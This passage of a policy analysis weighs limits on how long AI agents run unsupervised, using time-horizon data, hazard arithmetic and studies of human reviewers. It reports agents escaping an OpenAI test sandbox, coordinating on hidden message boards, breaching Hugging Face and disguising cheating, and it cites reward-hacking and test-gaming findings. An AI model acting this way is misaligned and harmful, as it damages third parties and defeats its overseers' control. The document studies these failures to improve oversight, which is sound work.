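- **Action space:** a description of everything the agent may do without a person.
- **Autonomy limit:** the longest sequence it may take before a human intervenes, with an explanation of how the developer measures length.
- **Safety evidence:** past performance, tests and evaluations covering shorter sequences.

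The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent, with different limits for different types of agent. An approved limit would bind like a rule, but "enough evidence" is a standard, and the regulator would have to apply it every time a developer asked for a higher limit.

Osogami expects developers to define actions and lengths in ways that let their agents do useful work. But developers would also benefit from definitions under which very little counts toward the limit, such as treating a whole script as one action. He responds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Taken literally, this would probably rule out today's coding agents, which can run almost any program they write.

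He also leaves open how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit. He suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down, and penalising companies that don't comply. He acknowledges that malicious users could get around the technical controls.

### Whether evidence from short runs carries over

The proposal depends on an inference from runs of T−1 steps to runs of T steps. Osogami sets out the reasoning mathematically in an appendix. Let g(z) be the risk of a run z, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable. Nobody knows g, but he assumes that similar runs have similar risks:

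|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

Here d is the distance between two runs, which in the simplest version is the difference in their step counts. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps has a risk of −1 or less. Every run of 1,001 steps then has a risk of zero or less, so it is acceptable. A run of 1,002 steps could have a risk of 1, which is unacceptable.

Each extension therefore uses up the safety margin, and the limit can't rise again until new evidence restores that margin. If gathering the evidence took a day for each added step, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 steps would take almost three years. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy.

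If distance depends only on length, the distance between two runs of the same length is zero, so the formula gives them the same risk even if one agent read files and the other transferred money. The evidence therefore has to cover the most dangerous run of each length. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion possible runs of ten steps. Osogami mentions measures that compare the actions themselves, but he considers length more broadly applicable, particularly for regulators.

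In practice, testers can try only a sample of possible runs. If 3,000 test runs all go well, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand goes wrong, provided that later runs resemble the tests. A company might accept that risk if a failure would only misplace a file, but the risk is far too high if a failure could cause human extinction.

Another difficulty is that actions can be harmless separately but harmful together. In a two-step example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent that reads confidential records from a database and then emails an outsider may have leaked them. Both actions would pass tests of one-step runs. Osogami could reply that the database read was never strongly acceptable, because he requires every run close to a strongly acceptable one to be acceptable too. But the regulator would have to examine two-step runs to discover this, which the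 inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

An agent might also behave differently on purpose. Osogami himself warns that agents may recognise tests and behave well in them, or act harmlessly until a preset date. An agent that waited until step 1,001 to cause harm would pass every 1,000-step test.

Even a well-behaved agent will meet new situations in longer runs. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that has often fixed a single bug in 50 steps may never have dealt with the consequences of its own earlier repairs.

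The evidence may also come from a model that is no longer in use. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A regulator would have to decide whether thousands of good runs by the old model justify the same limit for the new one.

Despite these objections, regulators could still use Osogami's procedure to raise a limit cautiously, by starting with short runs, allowing slightly longer ones and watching what happens. But they couldn't infer from it that the next length is safe. Osogami describes the proposal as a baseline for further research and says its assumptions need empirical verification.

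### The time a person would need

Task length can also be measured by how long a skilled person would take. Faster hardware and better models don't change this number, so a limit of eight human-hours of work between reviews would, in principle, allow as much work in 2030 as in 2026.

METR uses human time to measure how capable models are, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

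Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

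Horizons grew quickly during 2026. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6 at about twelve. METR's latest figures, published on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, are based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

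A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can do. METR says the term does not mean the length of time a model can work alone. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in ten hours, while a much weaker agent could run for a week and finish nothing. A law that set its limit at a model's time horizon would therefore use a measure of ability as if it measured unsupervised time.

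A legislature could still measure work by how long it would take a person, without using the time horizon, and limit how much of it an agent does between reviews. Somebody would then have to estimate that time for every job. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, even on tasks it has already timed. OpenAI instead used a model's estimates for its figures on tasks of more than eight hours. The legislature would also have to specify whose time to use. METR's professionals are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

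Even with careful timing, the estimates are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. A regulator could therefore be fairly sure that horizons were growing quickly without knowing whether a particular job took a person eight hours or eighteen.

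Doubling the time a task takes a person doesn't add a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them half an hour. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

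Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates, inferred from other test scores, with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models are weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

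Cheating can make a model's measured time horizon almost meaningless. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

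### Four hours with twenty sub-agents

In a hypothetical case, a lead agent works on a large software project for four hours. It plans alone for the first half-hour, then starts twenty sub-agents, which work in parallel for three hours. It spends the last half-hour combining their results. The numbers of steps, tokens and human-hours below are invented.

| Unit | Lead agent | Each sub-agent | Whole group |
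|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time, start to stop | 4 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Agent-hours (working time added up) | 4 | 3 | 64 |
| Steps | 200 | 300 | 6,200 |
| Steps that affect the outside world | 10 | 15 | 310 |
| Tokens | 2 million | 1.5 million | 32 million |
| Time a skilled person would need | 12 hours | 9 hours | 192 hours |

An eight-hour limit on clock time wouldn't affect this job. A limit of eight agent-hours would stop it after 51 minutes, because once the sub-agents start, the group uses 21 agent-hours every hour. If the work proceeds at a steady pace, a limit of eight human-hours would stop it after about 36 minutes.

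For steps, the result depends on whether the limit applies to each agent or to the group. No agent takes more than 300 steps, so none would reach a limit of 1,000 per agent. The group reaches 1,000 in just under an hour. Osogami's action graph would add the agents' steps together. If it counted only steps that affect the outside world, the total for the whole job would be 310.

A simple total counts 6,200 steps by one agent the same as one step by each of 6,200 agents. A lawmaker more worried about long chains of decisions than about the volume of work could count the longest chain in which each step depends on an earlier one. In this example, that chain would have about 350 steps: 25 by the lead agent while planning, 300 by a sub-agent and 25 by the lead agent at the end. Adding more sub-agents would increase the total but not the length of the longest chain.

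METR's convention for human time would give a different answer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. If the twenty sub-agents worked on unrelated parts, it would likewise count their work as a nine-hour task done twenty times. This makes sense for measuring ability, because the model never has to do anything harder than a nine-hour task. But reviewers would still have 180 human-hours of work to check.

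### Adding linked runs together

Now suppose the lead agent leaves notes when it finishes. Half an hour later, a second group starts from those notes and does the same amount of work, and no person looks at anything in between. A clock that restarts with each run would never reach an eight-hour limit.

The linked runs total 12,400 steps, 128 agent-hours and 384 human-hours. They ran for eight hours by the clock, which is just within an eight-hour limit. But eight and a half hours have passed since a person last reviewed anything, which is over the limit. Counting from the last human review avoids having to decide whether pauses between runs should count.

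The law would still have to define which runs are linked. At a software company, agents constantly read code that other agents wrote. If using any earlier result created a link, almost every run at the company would count as part of one run that had already exceeded its limit. If only a formal handover created a link, a firm could avoid the limit by leaving notes in a shared folder for the next agent to find.

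The limit could count earlier work toward a new run only when the new run uses material that nobody has reviewed. If an engineer reads and approves the first group's changes in the morning, an agent that builds on them starts from zero. If the engineer approves some of the changes and leaves the rest unreviewed, an agent that uses the rest starts with the hours or steps that went into them. An agent that worked every night from its own unreviewed notes would keep adding to its total until someone reviewed them.

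Companies would need to label each result with the run that produced it and record whether a person had reviewed it. This is fairly easy within one coding project, where software already tracks every change, but harder when agents belong to different teams or companies. Kaptein and colleagues describe two agents at a financial firm, one advising clients and one trading, that can break an information barrier together although neither breaks a rule alone. Someone has to see both agents' records to detect the breach. Osogami points out that an agent may pick up a stored result without any indication that it came from another run, so its own log wouldn't record the link.

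## Whether longer runs are more dangerous

A duration limit is based on the assumption that risk grows the longer an agent runs without review. Risk could grow in three ways. An agent that works for longer has more opportunities to do harm, just as a driver who covers more miles has more chances to crash. The agent could also become more dangerous as it goes on, so that its tenth hour is riskier than its first. Or harm that has already begun could grow until somebody notices it. How much a limit helps depends on which of these is happening.

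### The arithmetic of shorter runs

The hazard rate is the chance that a harmful course of action begins in the next hour, given that none has begun yet. Suppose it is always 0.1%. The chance that none begins in 100 hours is then 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance that one does. A hundred separate one-hour runs carry the same 9.5% chance, so splitting the work into shorter runs does not by itself reduce the risk. A limit would reduce the risk only if firms used agents for fewer hours in total, and they would then lose work in the same proportion.

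Now suppose that the hourly hazard is 0.0001 times the hours already run. It starts at zero and reaches 0.1% after ten hours and 1% after a hundred. The expected number of incidents in a run of T hours is:

0.0001 × T² ÷ 2

One 100-hour run has 0.5 expected incidents, while a hundred one-hour runs have 0.005 in total. This hundredfold reduction depends on each run starting afresh. If each run inherits whatever made the previous one dangerous, such as misleading notes, the hazard carries over and the total remains 0.5. A checkpoint that pauses an agent and then lets it resume also leaves the hazard unchanged, unless the reviewer corrects something.

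The hazard could also fall during a run, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions or has the wrong permissions may well go wrong early. If the hazard is 1% in the first hour and 0.05% in every later hour, the expected number of incidents is about 0.06 for one 100-hour run and 1 for a hundred one-hour runs. A law that led firms to restart their agents constantly would then cause more incidents.

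When damage accumulates, reviews have the separate benefit of ending incidents sooner. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.1% per hour, each incident costs $1,000 an hour, and the next review always ends it. Incidents begin, on average, halfway between reviews. With one review after 100 hours, the average incident lasts 50 hours and costs $50,000. The chance of an incident is about 10%, so the expected cost is about $5,000. Hourly reviews reduce the expected cost to about $50, although there are just as many incidents.

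| In 100 hours of work | Every 100 hours | Every 10 hours | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents, constant hazard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected incidents, rising hazard, fresh start each time | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Expected incidents, rising hazard, no fresh start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected incidents, falling hazard, fresh start each time | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Expected damage, constant hazard, $1,000 an hour until review | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |

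Some damage grows faster than this. If it grows with the square of the time it goes unnoticed, halving the interval between reviews cuts the average damage to a quarter. Other damage happens all at once, as when an agent emails confidential records to an outsider, and reviewing the run sooner afterward can't reduce it.

### Whether agents fail more as a task goes on

Most of the data on hazard rates concern task failure, which differs from misconduct because an agent can fail harmlessly or succeed by cheating. But if agents generally got worse at tasks the longer they ran, that would be some reason to expect more misconduct too.

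Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that a constant hazard rate might explain METR's results. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeded at half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the probability of success. Ord later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that METR's curves of success against task length can't establish such a decline.

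Differences in task difficulty can make the failure rate seem to fall as runs get longer, even when it is constant for every task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 40%. The average failure rate in the first hour is about 20%. By the ninth hour, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining runs is under 2%.

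Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task, since either way the agent has to survive two hours at the same risk. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than another first hour, so the success rate of single attempts drops to that level before the task reaches two hours. In Zhao's model:

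Probability that both attempts at a task of length t succeed = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Here S is the success rate of single attempts at tasks of a given length. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is greater and falls if k is smaller. Zhao calculates a k of about 1.6 from averages that another researcher published using METR's data. With that k, two attempts at a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one attempt at a task of an hour and a half.

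Zhao finds no model in METR's data whose hazard clearly falls. The estimates suggest a rising hazard for the five frontier models in one release, but in another release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, which nobody can check from these data. k could also come out above 1 simply because human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

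A model's earlier mistakes could plausibly raise the hazard as a run goes on, because they remain in the text it is working from and make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and finds it a significant cause of failure even in realistic tests of agents. A fresh start would remove the old mistakes, unless the agent had written them into its notes.

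### Misconduct in longer tests

Most direct tests of misconduct are much shorter than the runs a duration limit would interrupt. Many measure reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play series of games in which they could cheat, with 20 series for each model. The models often played several games before they discovered how to cheat. A constant chance of discovery per game would also produce such delays, so they aren't clear evidence that the risk per game rises during a run. Once a model had cheated, it almost certainly cheated again. This is more relevant to a limit, because a review soon after the first offence could have prevented most of the later ones. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

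In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a simulated attacker tried to make five models behave unsafely in conversations limited to either four or ten turns. The share of unsafe results was 43.3% with the shorter limit and 49.4% with the longer one. In a category of scenarios designed to expose instability over long interactions, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. If every turn had carried the same risk and every conversation had used all its turns, the overall rate would have risen from 43.3% to about 76%. More misconduct in longer tests is therefore not enough to prove that the risk per turn rose. The comparison doesn't prove that it fell either, because some conversations ended early and some scenarios were probably harder than others.

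Longer tasks can also involve kinds of work that shorter ones don't. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that cheating generally increased as tasks grew from two linked steps to seven, but most of the increase came at the fifth step, the first where the agent couldn't check its work against the criteria the graders would use. In tasks of six or seven steps, the rate levelled off or fell slightly. A checkpoint just before the fifth step might have been useful, but only because of what that step required.

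The size of the job matters in much the same way. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that reward hacking became more severe as the programs they had to write got longer. It attributes this mainly to large programs having many more interactions between parts than the tests cover. An agent that wrote a large program quickly could therefore cheat more than one that spent all night on a small one. However, some small tasks were difficult too, and some large ones were easy to divide up.

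To estimate a hazard rate for misconduct, researchers would need to record when each run first went wrong. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) comes fairly close. It audited 1,300 attempts at very long programming tasks, using a model to score each one on a scale from honest engineering, through a first action that looks like cheating, to deliberate cheating in the finished work. If researchers also recorded the hour of that first action and repeated each task many times, they could see whether the risk per hour rose. That action may be hard to find, since *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing agents' work are worse at locating the first error in the longest runs.

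### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of misconduct in long runs began in July 2026, when OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure what its models could do. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

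There were warning signs before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents had turned a shared store of software into a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the store crashed because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

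By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's analysis, reports that the attack involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

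Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents. OpenAI's tools raised an alert about the company's own agents on 19 July, and OpenAI connected those agents to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examine about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They caught some of its errors and say they probably missed others.

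The agents had found a way to produce the answer to any exercise long before they attacked Hugging Face. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says this took them less than four hours. They had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. So they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, and most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and stopped.

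### More effort and impossible tasks

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents tried increasingly risky strategies, outside their task, as they used more reasoning effort. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. These findings are the most direct evidence from the incident that longer work is riskier.

However, it doesn't show that the risk per hour rises during a run. Even if the chance of finding the board had been the same every hour, agents that worked longer would have been more likely to find it. OpenAI gives the share of agents that joined at each level of effort, but not whether the chance of joining per hour or per token rose.

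Long runs and misconduct could also occur together because impossible tasks cause both. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of these have no legitimate solution. These 198 were only 22% of the exercises but made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An agent that solves its exercise can stop, while one with an impossible exercise may go on until its budget runs out.

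The risk also depended on what other agents had already done. Wijk and colleagues found that agents launched on 10 and 11 July encountered an established message board and joined the attack very quickly, so by then a run could be dangerous almost from its start. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Safeguards also seem to have mattered a great deal. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. By the arithmetic above, shortening runs would achieve the same reduction only if the hazard rose steadily during a run and the work were split into a hundred runs, each starting completely fresh. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary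 coding agent would misbehave in a long run, though it shows how far a group of agents can go.

### What a limit on each run would have changed

Nobody has tested how these agents would have behaved under a duration limit, so this can only be inferred from the published timeline.

An eight-hour limit could have prevented the incident if someone had reviewed the work properly. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, Greenwich time, so they would have reached a checkpoint at about 05:00. The first unauthorised messages they know of had appeared by 17:00 that day. The agent that founded the main message board discovered that it could leave text in the shared store seven hours before it used the store to ask for help. A reviewer who looked at its work during those hours might have seen what it was doing and stopped it.

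If the limit had only ended each run, the agents could have continued through their successors. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder passed its notes to a new agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The new agent then directed hundreds of others. A time limit on each run would have restarted at this handover, and a shorter limit might have led to more handovers. A law that added linked runs together would have covered both runs in principle. But OpenAI had not linked them itself, so it would have had to discover the message board to know that they should be counted together.

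At about 01:30 on 12 July, something like a mass time-out stopped a large share of the agents on the board at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know why. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, but stopping many agents together probably also slowed the group down.

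It didn't end the problem. The next day, remaining agents obtained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain that access. Erasing everything had not helped for long either, since new messages appeared within a day of the tests restarting on 7 July. OpenAI also says that the model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board, and that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. New runs of that model could therefore start with dangerous habits even without notes from earlier agents.

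The strongest argument for regular review is how long the harm lasted. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. If OpenAI had reviewed the whole test every eight hours, it would have done so about 33 times, including several times before the break-in. But people had already seen warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. Reviewing each agent individually would also have taken a great deal of work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and even 10,000 running continuously would need 30,000 reviews a day under an eight-hour limit.

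OpenAI's remedies depend mainly on what agents do. It says the software it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Under these measures, an agent could be stopped in its first hour or allowed to work for days.

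### Harm that happens between checkpoints

Parts of the attack were too fast for a limit measured in working days. According to Intelliway, the intruders went from their first foothold to full control of some of Hugging Face's production machines in 4 hours and 53 minutes. If a single agent had done this, starting at a random point between checkpoints eight hours apart, it would have had a 39% chance of finishing before the next checkpoint. With hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, stopping one at the right moment might have made little difference.

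Individual decisions took minutes or less. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The attempt to gain administrative control of an account at Anthropic was similarly quick. Even with hourly reviews, a six-minute event has a 90% chance of falling entirely between two of them.

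## What human review at the limit achieves

A checkpoint ends a harmful course of action only if the reviewer notices the harm and then stops it. The arithmetic for shorter runs depends on the next reviewer always doing both. But a reviewer can miss the problem, or see it and let the work continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. No published study seems to have tested people on reviewing several hours of an agent's work and deciding whether it may continue, which is the task a duration limit would give them. The closest evidence comes from people who approve single actions and people who check finished jobs.

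### One dangerous command

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

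The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout.

Testers also added little to what the classifier caught. The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and testers refused six of those. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

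In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this kind of behaviour to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention by itself. The planted command is better evidence, because everyone should have refused it. The figure for plans shows that people do say no when a question seems worth thinking about. But it doesn't measure how well they catch bad plans, since many users presumably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and nobody knows how many bad plans they accept.

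The experiment also differs from a checkpoint. The testers were working on an artificial project, so a bad command could not have harmed them. They judged one line of text in the middle of other work, whereas a reviewer at a checkpoint could read the changes and run the program. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the decline from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers were still clicking after 50 prompts. The study gives no false alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they probably don't explain a gap this large.

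Studies by researchers outside the company also find that people approve many actions they shouldn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

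People catch a larger share of problems when problems are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests were unsafe, and people who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of those. Both rates are several times Anthropic's. A firm whose agents seldom misbehave should probably expect a rate closer to Anthropic's, because its reviewers will be used to finding nothing.

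### Checking finished work

The task most like a checkpoint review comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people who could program in Python. A coding agent wrote a short function, and the participant could read it, test it and question the agent before handing the function over. Some functions contained a silent defect, an error that the built-in checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

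Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but it was often too general to help, such as running the supplied example again. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that they hadn't missed one at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

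*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the users noticed. The researchers then built an interface that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

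Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Review at a duration limit could fail in the same way, because a person with eight hours of work to review will be tempted to rely on the agent's summary.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 users of agents rated different kinds of failure and considered the more severe ones harder to notice. These are opinions, not measurements, but if they are right, an average detection rate overstates how well review protects against serious harm.

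Some evidence is more favourable to human oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they were watching it live, which took a lot of attention. Firms hope to avoid this by letting agents run unsupervised.

### The best interval between reviews

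The best interval between reviews depends on the cost of a review, how fast harm accumulates and how often a review finds it. Let c be the cost of one review, including the time the agent spends waiting. Let λ be the hazard rate per hour, h the harm an incident does each hour until someone detects it, and T the number of hours between reviews.

Reviews cost c/T per hour of agent work. If every review is perfect, the average incident again lasts half the interval, or T/2 hours. The total is:

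Cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

Shortening the interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −c/T² + λh/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/λh)

Suppose a review costs $50, the hazard is 1% an hour and an incident does $1,000 of damage an hour, so that λh is $10. The best interval between reviews is then √10, or about 3.2 hours. At that interval, the firm spends about $16 an hour on reviews and can expect about the same in damage.

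The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate at which harm accumulates, so it only halves when harm accumulates four times as fast. A firm that pays for only a quarter of the harm will therefore choose an interval twice as long as it should, which is an economic argument for having a legal limit at all.

Now suppose that each review detects an incident with probability q. On average it takes 1/q reviews to find it. The first comes half an interval after the incident begins and each later one comes a full interval after the last, so the average delay is:

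T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

Replacing T/2 with this delay in the cost formula gives a new best interval:

T* = √(c ÷ [λh(1/q − 1/2)])

If reviewers catch 13.6% of incidents, as Anthropic's testers did with commands, the best interval falls from 3.2 hours to about 51 minutes.

| Share of incidents each review detects | Best interval | Average delay before detection | Cost per hour of agent work |
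|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours | $32 |
| 39% (silent defects in code) | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours | $64 |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands) | 51 minutes | 5.9 hours | $117 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 30 minutes | 9.9 hours | $198 |

Even with a review every 51 minutes, the average incident would last almost six hours. With reviewers this poor and an eight-hour limit, it would last about 55 hours.

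The formula is optimistic in treating each review as an independent chance to catch an incident. A reviewer who missed an incident because the agent's notes didn't mention it will probably miss it next time for the same reason. The formula also covers only harm that builds up over time, not damage that happens all at once.

### When more reviews make reviewers worse

A person reviewing each of ten agents every 51 minutes would do more than 90 reviews in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% after 50 prompts. If this reviewer's catch rate fell that low, the formula would give an interval of 30 minutes, or nearly 160 reviews a shift, which would presumably tire the reviewer further.

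Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about automation in general. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents will learn to produce that kind of work.

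Attention may fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who had just seen the agent fail visibly then fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. In a second group, where the agent completed one task correctly in between, participants fixed only one of 11. That group had just six people, so the result is only suggestive.

Nobody has measured how detection changes with the interval between checkpoints, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. The example uses the same costs and hazard as before.

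| Hours between reviews | Share each review detects | Review cost per hour | Expected damage per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | $100 | $98 | $198 |
| 1 | 15% | $50 | $62 | $112 |
| 3 | 40% | $17 | $60 | $77 |
| 8 | 60% | $6 | $93 | $100 |

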